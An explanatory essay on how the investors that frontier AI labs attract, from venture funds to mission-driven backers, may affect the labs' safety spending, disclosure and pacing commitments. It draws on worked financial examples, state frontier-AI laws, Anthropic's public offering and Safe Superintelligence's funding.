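# How the choice of investors shapes the safety commitments of AI labs

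## How AI labs raise money and what they promise about safety

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training these models takes so much computing power that most labs cannot pay for it from sales alone. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company's profits, but independent labs have to sell stakes to outside investors or borrow. To raise this money, they make capability claims, which are statements about what their AI can do or will soon do. Many of these labs also promise to spend money on safety, publish what they find, and hold back models that look dangerous. It is unclear whether the investors who respond to bold capability claims go on to weaken these promises.

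### Selling a share of a company

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. Suppose two founders own all one million shares of a small company, and an investor pays $2 million for 250,000 new shares, or $8 each. The company now has 1.25 million shares, of which the investor owns 20% and the founders 80%. Its valuation after the round is $10 million, the $8 share price multiplied by all 1.25 million shares, even though the investor paid only $2 million.

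A year later the company looks more promising, and a second investor pays $10 million for 312,500 new shares at $32 each, which values the company at $50 million. The founders have sold nothing, but dilution from the new shares has cut their stake from 80% to 64%, and the first investor's from 20% to 16%. The founders probably don't mind, since their stake has risen in value from $8 million to $32 million. But votes usually go with shares, so the share price also affects how much control they keep. At $16 a share, the same $10 million would have bought a third of the company instead of a fifth. Founders who can persuade investors that the company will be worth a great deal give away less of it, so they always have a reason to make large claims.

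An initial public offering is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States the company must first file a prospectus, or S-1, with the securities regulator, and banks then collect orders and adjust the price to demand. In early November Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million. Existing holders sold about 24 million of these shares and kept the proceeds. The other 956 million were new shares, which raised roughly $79 billion for the company before fees. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the new shares diluted earlier owners by about 5%.

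### Why venture funds look for a few huge successes

A venture fund pools money from pension funds, endowments and rich families, buys stakes in young companies, and usually has to return the money within about ten years. Most of these investments disappoint. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied the records of one early-stage fund that had come across more than 8,000 startups. The companies it backed did better than the ones it evaluated and turned down, so the fund had some skill. Even so, only 32% of the companies it backed went on to raise more than $10 million in venture money, and only 13% raised more than $25 million. These figures cover a single fund and measure money raised rather than profit, but they suggest that few companies grow large even after a competent investor has picked them.

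Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Ten fail, nine return what the fund put in, and one returns sixty times the fund's investment. The fund has turned $100 million into $345 million, and $300 million of that came from one company. Without that company, the fund would have lost more than half its money. So when a fund manager considers a new company, the chance that it will fail matters less than how big it could get if it succeeds.

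Risk appetite is the amount of uncertainty an investor will accept for a given average return. An investor with $5 million might choose between a company that is certain to double the money and one that has a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying it by sixty and is otherwise worthless. The second company returns three times the stake on average but fails 95% of the time. Someone putting all their savings into one company would be unwise to choose it. A fund that divides its money equally among twenty such companies, each independent of the others, has about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and one success is enough to triple the fund.

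All of this concerns commercial risk. An investor who tolerates the risk of bankruptcy won't necessarily tolerate a model that helps someone build a weapon. But the two risks are connected, because the fund can lose at most $5 million, however much damage the company does to other people.

### Who invests, and when

Philanthropic backers tend to come first, when a lab has an idea but no product. They want the lab to do some good and may ask for no financial return, but few can fund a frontier model. Venture funds invest once there is a team or a prototype to judge. They want to sell their stake for many times what they paid, through a public offering or a takeover, before the fund has to repay its own investors.

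As training costs outgrow venture funds, strategic investors become more important. These are companies, such as cloud providers and chipmakers, that want the lab to buy their products as well as a profit on its shares. They often pair the investment with a compute commitment, a contract under which the lab pays for computing capacity for years ahead, frequently with a minimum payment regardless of demand. A cloud provider can make a good profit from a lab whose shares don't rise in value, as long as the lab keeps buying. State funds, which invest a government's savings, also tend to join the larger and later rounds. They can wait decades for a return, and some want data centers or access to the technology in their own countries.

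Lenders have different incentives from other funders. Someone who lends a lab $5 million at 8% interest gets $400,000 a year and the principal back, whether the lab ends up worth a trillion dollars or merely survives. If the lab fails, the lender can lose the whole loan. Lenders therefore look for steady revenue or hardware they can seize, and they write conditions into the loan.

Public shareholders are the last to invest, and they range from pension funds to people trading on their phones. Most want growth, and they seldom argue with management because they can sell their shares in seconds. A lab that takes their money accepts much heavier legal duties to disclose information.

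Some investors depart from these tendencies. A venture partner may care a great deal about preventing catastrophe, and the managers of a charity's endowment may care only about returns. Whether investors can get what they want also depends on their control rights, which are legal powers such as electing directors, vetoing decisions or withholding promised money.

### Promises about spending, disclosure and pacing

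A spending commitment is a promise to set aside money, staff or computing capacity for safety work, such as a fifth of the lab's computing capacity. A disclosure commitment is a promise to tell outsiders something, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities each time a new model comes out. A pacing commitment is a promise to slow the training or release of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. For example, a lab might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has working safeguards against that use.

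Labs usually put their disclosure and pacing promises in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no tests to look for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments to the US government. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Some of them may have had protections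 they didn't disclose, because the study counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and companies have decent reasons not to describe their security. The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell which companies had kept this one.

Three US states have since turned part of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. In all three states, the heaviest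 duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Lab must publish and follow a safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
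| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Lab must name its large owners to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Much disclosure is compulsory, or soon will be. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Labs may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

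The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of them sets a minimum budget for safety, so spending on it remains voluntary.

The state laws discussed here only partly cover pacing. None orders a lab to slow down, but a lab that writes a condition for pausing into its framework must follow it, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines for labs that break their own frameworks. A lab under pressure can still lawfully drop a pacing promise by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York legislators cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million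 to $1 million. By comparison, Anthropic's new shares were worth about $79 billion at the offering price.

Two provisions deal with investors directly. In New York and Illinois, a privately held lab must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded lab must list only owners of 50% or more, and a widely held company may have none. Federal securities rules narrow this gap, since they already require holders of more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stakes. Illinois also bars an auditor and a lab from having a financial interest in each other, so an investor cannot audit a lab it has a stake in.

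Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that could change this by overriding state laws on AI development for three years.

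### Choosing a lab and changing it

Suppose the members of a running club cover five kilometers in 24 minutes on average, and other people in the town take 30. Some of that gap may come from the club's coaching, but keen runners are also more likely to join. If the members would have taken 28 minutes without the club, coaching accounts for four of the six minutes, and they would have been two minutes faster than the others anyway. Nobody can observe the 28-minute figure, because the members did join.

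The same problem comes up with investors. A selection effect is a difference between companies that exists because certain investors chose certain companies. Investor influence is a change in a company's conduct that its investors cause after they put money in, and the finance literature calls it the treatment effect. Any gap in conduct between labs with different backers is the sum of the two:

observed gap = investor influence + selection effect

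Suppose five labs have patient investors and five have impatient ones. Four of the labs with patient investors publish full test results, and only one of the others does. Perhaps every lab settled its habits before it raised any money, and the patient investors sought out open labs. Or perhaps all ten labs used to publish full results, but the impatient investors persuaded four of their labs to stop, and one lab with patient investors stopped for its own reasons. Both histories would produce the same correlation between investor type and openness, so the correlation alone can't show which one happened.

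Investor influence is more plausible if a lab changed course soon after the money arrived and had not already been drifting that way. A case where a lab ended up with an investor by accident, without either side choosing the other, would be stronger evidence, but such accidents are rare and there are only a handful of frontier labs. A lab can also attract investors who suit its plans and then be influenced by them, for example if a founder's bold claim attracts an impatient investor who then pushes for speed. A huge computing bill could also lead a lab both to seek impatient investors and to shorten its safety tests, even if no investor asked for anything.

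Three views differ on how investors affect a lab's conduct. On the first, bold capability claims attract investors who want speed, and these investors then limit safety spending, disclosure and pacing. On the second, safety promises attract investors who have reasons to want those promises kept. On the third, competition between labs and the cost of computing drive conduct, and a lab would behave much the same whoever owned it. The difference matters because replacing a lab's investors would change its conduct only if they were influencing it.

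## The case that bold claims attract investors who want speed

Suppose a founder tells investors that very powerful AI is a few years away and that the lab will be among the first to build it. Investors who depend on rare, enormous wins value that prospect more than anyone else, so they offer to pay the most for shares. That price makes sense only if the lab moves fast. When the founder later wants to spend a year on safety tests, the delay threatens the value of the investors' shares, and they push back.

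People can hold this view without thinking that anyone is a villain. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says of the money behind the labs, "That capital bets on speed," and adds that this "is not a story about greed". It attributes the problem to an arrangement of companies, investors and countries that leaves nobody in a position to refuse.

### From the claim to the price

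*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that venture funds' reliance on a few huge successes affects how they treat companies after investing, as well as which ones they pick. Unlike a fund, a founder usually has most of their wealth in a single company and may prefer a good chance of a modest success. So funds look for founders who like risk, and try to win over those who don't. The paper quotes the investor Josh Kopelman, who says he sells "jet fuel" and that some people "don't want to build a jet".

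According to Broughman and Wansley, funds offer reluctant founders an unspoken deal. If the founder pursues a riskier plan, the fund lets the founder stay in charge and sell some shares early, and it softens the consequences for the founder if the company fails.

Their worked example shows how much the expected strategy can affect the share price. A startup needs $20 million in two installments. Its safe plan would leave it worth between $12 million and $75 million, or $33 million on average. Its risky plan would leave it worthless half the time and worth $50 million or $150 million otherwise, for an average of $50 million. In the first round, an investor who expects the safe plan pays about $230,000 for each 1% of the company, and one who expects the risky plan pays $700,000. Part of that gap arises because the second investor's shares also entitle it to get its money back before the founder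 receives anything. If both investors bought ordinary shares, the one expecting the risky plan would pay $400,000, still nearly three-quarters more than the one expecting the safe plan.

Suppose the founder switches to the safe plan the day after selling ordinary shares at that price. A 1% stake bought for $400,000 is then worth $230,000. The investor has lost over 40%, even though the company is now less likely to fail.

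There is some evidence that investors push companies to grow faster. Broughman and Wansley recount how Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, told an investor on his board that he planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. The investor replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits also let unlicensed staff sell insurance until regulators in Washington state investigated. The investor didn't ask for that, but a company rushing to hire salespeople has an obvious reason to skip the licensing exam.

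Broughman and Wansley can't observe most private conversations between funds and founders, so they rely on anecdotes like this and on investors' public advice. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, tells fast-growing startups to "let fires burn", meaning they should leave long-term risks alone until they threaten the company's survival. But Hoffman accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management, and frontier AI is probably more like synthetic biology than a networking site.

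### From the price to the pressure

*Who Can Say No?* appeared in October 2026, a month after the heads of several leading labs said that AI was advancing too fast and that no lab could slow down alone. It is mainly about authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues define a person as having control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the damage, and if they have something to lose by failing to act. They want every lab to state publicly who inside it can say no, who outside it checks its decisions, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

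The paper argues that investors could say no to the AI labs but don't, and that they "have priced speed, not risk". It cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Nobody can take back the money already spent on building, the paper argues, and the rest depends on the same bet. It concludes that capital "will not let the companies slow down either".

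The $517 billion is weaker support for this than it looks. It measures what a lab has agreed to pay its suppliers, and a lab with bills of that size would need fast-growing revenue whoever owned its shares. The paper also names no investor who blocked a delay. And its own remedy assumes that investors could change sides. It asks pension funds, asset managers and state funds to put the three questions to the labs, publish which labs have answered, vote accordingly, and if necessary refuse to invest. If they can do all that, then capital doesn't have to favor speed, and it matters a good deal which investors a lab has. (Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind they want labs to record, which is a reason for caution about the remedy more than the diagnosis.)

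In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI products, points out that many AI startups lose money heavily and depend on new investment to survive. A startup that fails to gain on its competitors, or to increase revenue as promised, may lose its backers. Its owners then have to shut it down or sell it to someone willing to pursue growth more aggressively. So a founder who insists on caution may end up handing the lab to a less cautious owner.

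Trout bases this partly on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can go bankrupt either because it earns too little or because it causes an accident and has to pay for the damage. If accident claims are the main threat to its survival, the firm may take more care than is best for society. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes too little care, because spending money on precautions makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat for most AI startups, since they worry constantly about falling behind a rival, while a catastrophe is rare and uncertain. Studies of other industries have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin profit margins, although Trout notes that tight budgets could explain this without any fear of bankruptcy.

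A lab short of cash would face this pressure even with patient shareholders, but a bold claim raises the target. If a founder has promised investors that revenue will triple, doubling it is a disappointment, and a few months of extra testing are harder to justify.

Investors who want speed can still support some safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a lab that fixes the problem sells more. Trout expects competition to fix frequent, visible failures like this. The conflict is over rare catastrophes, where precautions slow a lab down now and may never produce a visible benefit.

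### An invented example with two plans

In a hypothetical example, a lab needs $1 billion and can follow a fast plan or a careful one. The fast plan has a 10% chance of producing a firm worth $100 billion and otherwise produces nothing. The careful plan has a 40% chance of producing a firm worth $10 billion and a 60% chance of producing one worth $1 billion.

| | Fast plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
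| Expected value | $10 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Share of the firm sold to raise $1 billion at that value | 10% | About 22% |
| Value to a risk-averse investor | $1 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| Value to an investor who wants caution for its own sake | $2 billion | $5.6 billion |

A risk-neutral investor cares only about the average outcome and so would pay up to the expected value. A founder choosing between the plans therefore gives up less than half as much of the company by promising to go fast.

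The risk-averse investor in the table scores each outcome by the square root of the firm's value in billions of dollars, so a firm worth a hundred times as much scores only ten times as high. The fast plan scores 0.1 × √100 = 1, the same as a guaranteed $1 billion. The careful plan scores 0.4 × √10 + 0.6 × √1, or about 1.86, the same as a guaranteed $3.5 billion.

Risk appetite alone doesn't lead risk-neutral investors to own the fast lab and risk-averse investors the careful one, because shares go to whoever bids most. The risk-neutral investor outbids the risk-averse one for both labs, by $10 billion to $1 billion for the fast lab and $4.6 billion to $3.5 billion for the careful one.

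Labs' plans can sort investors by their attitude to risk when money is scarce. Suppose a careful lab and a fast lab each need $1 billion, but risk-neutral investors have only $1 billion in total. Risk-averse investors would fund the careful lab at a valuation of $3.5 billion. A risk-neutral investor who slightly beat that price would get about $1.32 of expected value per dollar, and could do better by investing in the fast lab at any valuation below about $7.6 billion. The fast lab would welcome such an offer, because risk-averse investors would want the entire company for their $1 billion. So the risk-neutral money goes to the fast lab, and risk-averse investors fund the careful one.

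This kind of sorting should weaken as more money becomes available. Anthropic enlarged its public offering and raised the price at the same time, which suggests there were plenty of willing buyers.

Sorting can also happen when money is plentiful, if some investors value caution for its own sake. The investor in the last row of the table would pay $5.6 billion for the careful firm, $1 billion more than its expected value, but only $2 billion for the fast one. This investor outbids the risk-neutral one for the careful firm but not for the fast one. The careful firm can then raise its $1 billion by selling about 18% of itself instead of 22%. In this case, investors who want speed end up with only the fast firm because others will pay more for the careful one.

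The founder's own attitude to risk complicates this. A founder with the same square-root preferences would value a 90% stake in the fast firm at $0.9 billion and a 78% stake in the careful one at about $2.7 billion, and so would choose to be careful even though most investors pay far more for speed. There may therefore be a selection effect, in which the founders who make bold claims and stick to them are unusually fond of risk and might have rushed no matter who owned the shares.

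The investors' influence would show if such a founder later switched to the careful plan. The switch could anger an investor who had paid $1 billion for 10% of the fast firm, because the stake would then be worth only $460 million. A risk-averse shareholder with the same 10% would welcome the switch, because by the square-root measure the stake would rise from $100 million to about $350 million.

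### Whether caution lowers the price

If this view is right, investors should offer less for shares in a lab that promises caution. The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that month that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion anyway, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a stock market listing "ill-advised". Anthropic's shares still sold in November for more than the range it had first proposed, so public talk of slowing down didn't deter investors.

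Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down, and that a lab that slows along with its rivals keeps its place. A safety promise also lowers a lab's share price only to the extent that investors expect the lab to act on it. If they thought there was a 30% chance that the promise would halt the fast plan for good, the fast firm would be worth $7 billion instead of $10 billion, and the founder would have to sell about 14% of it to raise $1 billion. If they thought there was no chance, the firm would still be worth $10 billion. A high share price could therefore mean either that investors don't mind caution or that they don't expect the lab to be cautious.

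The final valuation of $1.5 trillion was well short of $2 trillion, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because investors had other worries. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported in October that the company had told prospective investors about rapid but slowing revenue growth, and that some of them came away expecting the company to restrain its valuation target. That supports the idea that the price assumed growth, but the disappointment was over revenue, with no stated connection to safety. By mid-November, financing costs were also rising and investors feared an AI bubble, according to Condon's *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026).

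### Who pays if something goes wrong

So far the example has counted only what the firm is worth to its owners. Suppose the fast plan also adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that harms other people. This adds an expected harm of 2% of the damage the accident would do. The fast plan is worth $5.4 billion more than the careful one on average, so it is worse for society if an accident would do more than $270 billion in damage ($5.4 billion divided by 2%).

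The fast plan would still be the better investment, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only their stake. Even if every extra accident destroyed a firm that would otherwise have succeeded, the plan's chance of producing $100 billion would fall from 10% to 8%. It would then be worth $8 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the careful plan. Broughman and Wansley make the same complaint about venture-backed companies in general, arguing that the fund and the founder strike a bargain that suits them both while outsiders bear risks without compensation.

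Courts can make the firm pay for this damage, but only up to what it has. Trout judged in 2025 that many AI startups would probably be unable to pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, while giants such as Microsoft and Alphabet easily could. Anthropic was probably among the startups at risk then. After its public offering, it could survive a claim of that size but might not survive one of $270 billion.

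Trout thinks the race for market share and the fear of falling behind matter at least as much as this problem. The argument rests partly on intuition: Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the largest asset managers, pension funds and state funds own parts of nearly every large company in the world. A disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than their stake in one lab. A venture fund that owns only young technology companies has less to lose, so limited liability probably distorts its choices more.

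### What a capability claim tells investors

Anyone can say that their lab will build powerful AI soon. The claim is a useful signal only if founders lose something by making it falsely. If they don't, false claims hurt honest founders as well as investors. Suppose a successful firm would be worth $100 billion, and of the founders who advertise a 10% chance of success, half really have one and half have a 5% chance. An investor who can't tell them apart should assume 7.5% and value each firm at $7.5 billion. To raise $1 billion, every founder then has to sell about 13% of the firm. If investors knew the true odds, an honest founder would sell 10% and an exaggerator 20%. Once investors discount every claim, honest founders have a reason to exaggerate too.

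Venture funds have a partial defense against founders who overclaim. They usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back before the founders receive anything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (2023) summarizes the conventional explanation of how this protects them. A founder who secretly expects a mediocre result will be reluctant to accept such terms, so accepting them makes a bold claim more believable.

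The same terms make caution less attractive to founders. In the invented example, the careful plan has a 60% chance of producing a firm worth $1 billion. An investor with preferred stock would take all of it, leaving the founders with nothing. Their reward would come almost entirely from bigger wins. This is one of the main arguments in Broughman and Wansley's article, and it implies that founders can be under pressure to take risks even if no investor ever complains about a delay.

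Investors also differ in how likely they think the fast plan is to succeed. One who gives it a 15% chance would pay up to $15 billion for the firm, while one who gives it a 5% chance would pay up to $5 billion. The shares go to whoever finds the claim most convincing, even if money is plentiful and nobody values caution for its own sake. A related problem is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the value of what is for sale. Trout applies this to the labs, and suggests that the company most willing to build powerful AI quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. The investors who pay the most for a share of that company may also be the ones who most underestimate it. Experience does little to correct this kind of mistake, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to get much practice at judging them.

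A founder can also make a bold claim about capability without promising speed. One founder might say that their lab can build a very powerful system within three years and will do so. Another might say that their lab could build it within three years but will wait until it knows how to control it. Both make the same technical claim, but an investor who believes it should value the two companies very differently. The case in this section is strongest when founders make the technical claim without saying whether they will wait.

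### Whether accurate claims count as bait

Some bold claims about AI have since come true. It seems unfair to call an accurate forecast a ploy to attract money, because the founder may have been telling investors what was about to happen.

But the sorting mechanism doesn't require anyone to lie. In the two-plan example, the fast lab has a 10% chance of success, and its founder says so. Investors who want a small chance of an enormous win still pay the most for it, and still lose money if the founder slows down. Trout similarly argues that whether the labs are right that human-level AI will transform the world is "somewhat beside the point", because the people making decisions seem to believe it and act accordingly. Trout is writing about competition between labs, but the argument also applies to investors.

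A bold claim can also raise its own odds of coming true by attracting money, since the fast lab has no chance without $1 billion. The claim can be both a forecast and a sales pitch, and even if it comes true, we still can't tell which the founder intended.

The objection does count against the idea that founders' words determine who invests. Investors may have responded to the technology itself, which they could test, and paid little attention to the speeches. If so, a more modest founder with the same models would have ended up with the same owners. Testing this would require comparing how investors respond to different claims about the same technology.

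## The case that safety promises attract their own investors

Suppose a founder tells investors that the lab will hold back any model it can't make safe, even if a rival gets ahead. Many investors would lose interest. Those who stayed would either care about preventing a disaster or think a trusted lab will earn more, and both groups would have a reason to object if the founder later skipped a safety test. On this view, a safety promise attracts investors who will help the lab keep it, much as bold claims about capability are supposed to attract investors who want speed.

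An investor who wants profit and one who wants to prevent a catastrophe will both pay for a test that catches a fault before customers do, so their motives are hard to tell apart while safety is cheap. They disagree only when a precaution costs more than the lab gets back from it.

### When safety becomes expensive

Imagine a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident at a lab from 6% to 2%. An accident would cost the lab $10 billion in lost business, and would also do $50 billion of damage to other people that the lab never has to pay for. An investor should support the measure if

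yearly cost < 4% × (loss to the lab + w × damage to others)

where w is how much the investor cares about a dollar lost by other people, compared with a dollar lost by the lab. Someone who cares only about profit has a w of zero and would support spending up to $400 million a year. Someone with a w of 0.2 would go up to $800 million, and someone who counts other people's losses in full would go up to $2.4 billion. If the measure costs $600 million, the profit-seeker wants to cancel it and the other two want to keep it.

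A profit-seeking investor's support for safety spending depends partly on whether customers care about safety. If customers stop caring, the lab loses less business after an accident, so less spending is worthwhile. A mission-driven investor will also object to the spending if they think an accident would do little damage, however much they care about other people.

### Safety as a selling point

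In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public offering, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses and that a safety lapse would drive customers away. If both statements are right, even a shareholder who cares only about profit should want the company to be careful.

At least one investor seems to have reasoned this way years earlier. In 2023, while Anthropic was raising its $750 million Series D, the investor sat with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a dinner. Amodei became so worked up about the risks of AI that "his body twisted", according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). This made an impression on the investor, who believed that large language models would never succeed unless people could trust them.

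The investor, who spoke anonymously, was recalling the dinner about three years later, after the investment had done extremely well. That success may have changed how the investor remembered the reasons for investing. Amodei's fear may also have signaled that he expected the technology to be capable, and an investor could have left the dinner thinking mainly that AI was going to be very powerful.

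A safety stance can also put customers off. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warned more broadly that its position on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages are weak evidence of how likely the losses are. They do show that a profit-seeking investor could see a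 safety stance as a risk as well as an advantage.

Standing firm probably made financial sense in the first weeks of the dispute. Mathews reports that the military contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, and that Anthropic's app became the most downloaded on both Apple and Android phones. The company's investors still disagreed about whether it had done the right thing. One of them, Patrick Hable, thought the dispute would be good for the company, but said Amodei had done the right thing "even if that would be a net negative". An investor with a mission should take that position, though it is easier to take when he expects the company to benefit.

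The profit motive also encourages only some kinds of safety. A bank choosing between two AI models can check how often each one makes things up or leaks data, but it can't easily check whether a lab would stop training a dangerous model. A lab also needs only to look somewhat safer than its competitors to win a cautious customer, so a profit-seeking investor will pay for a small lead. If every lab is careless, even the safest one could be far from safe.

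### Investors who accept lower returns

Many investors say they care about more than money, but that is easy to say. *Impact Investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) examines what investors did, comparing ordinary venture funds with those that aim for a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit.

They first estimated the return that investors could have expected from each fund, given what was known at the time. They then used each investor's choice of funds to estimate how much a higher expected return and a social aim each raised the chance of an investment. Comparing the two effects shows how much expected return a social aim is worth to an investor. Suppose an investor has a 1% chance of choosing a typical fund. If an extra percentage point of expected return raises that chance to 1.1%, and a social aim raises it to 1.3%, then the social aim is worth three percentage points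 of return to the investor.

By the paper's estimate, investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower in exchange for the social aim. The impact funds actually returned 4.7 points a year less than ordinary ones. If an ordinary fund grows by 15% a year and an impact fund by 12%, then after ten years $100 million becomes about $405 million in the first and $311 million in the second, so the impact investor has given up about $94 million.

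The result held up when Barber and colleagues allowed for the possibility that some investors settled for impact funds because the best ordinary funds turned them away. But investors may not always have accepted lower returns out of generosity. Foundations and development organizations were willing to give up returns, as one would expect, but so were public pension funds and other investors who face political pressure.

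The research supports this view's assumption that some investors will pay extra for a company whose aims they share. It measures what investors choose, not what they do once they own a stake, so it doesn't show that they defend those aims. The funds in the study also weren't investing in frontier labs, where the sums are far larger and a safety promise usually means avoiding harm instead of doing visible good.

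Anthropic's earliest backers look more like these investors than most of its later backers do. Mathews notes that many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested in the first round, has said that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want venture funds' pursuit of profit to strongly influence their early strategy. If so, the founders were choosing their investors and may have accepted worse terms to do it.

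An investor with a mission may not want the lab to slow down. Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so a higher share price pays for more safety work. He could sincerely want both caution and growth, but the two will sometimes conflict. Other people who worry about AI have refused to invest in Anthropic because they didn't want to endorse the company or acquire a financial reason to think well of it. The people most likely to object to a broken promise may therefore never become shareholders.

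### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) should be the clearest test of whether a safety promise can raise money, because it had no customers to reassure. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever said that SSI would go straight to building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would release no intermediate products and ignore short-term commercial pressure (余, 2026, *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*).

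| | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and others |
| Early 2025 | $2 billion (reported) | $32 billion (reported) | No official announcement |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

This list of rounds may be incomplete. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, cites data company PitchBook's figure of $7 billion raised before Nvidia's investment, but the two earlier rounds total only $3 billion. SSI has announced little about its finances since 2024, so the rest may have come from investments it never made public.

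The promise didn't scare investors away. SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in about half a year while the company had nothing to sell. But its backers in 2024 included some of the best-known venture funds in Silicon Valley, and they had a good commercial reason to invest even if they didn't care about safety. Sutskever had worked on many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and the company was promising superintelligence, which is a very bold claim about capability.

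SSI's plan also suits an investor looking for a rare, enormous win. A lab that sells chatbots along the way can end up as a decent medium-sized business. SSI refused to do that, which ruled out most modest outcomes and made its likely outcomes closer to huge success or failure. Financially, its safety promise is more like the fast plan in the earlier two-plan example than the careful one. We therefore can't tell from this case which investors wanted safety and which wanted a long shot, but it does show that a founder with a strong enough record can raise billions without promising a product soon.

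The funding didn't make SSI very open, either. In its first two years it published no research, and its website had little more than a mission statement and a recruitment page, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), another Chinese report. Outsiders can't tell how much of SSI's work concerned safety, though a small lab may have decent reasons to keep its methods secret. Nor could an investor without privileged access tell, even one who wanted to hold the company to the promise in its name.

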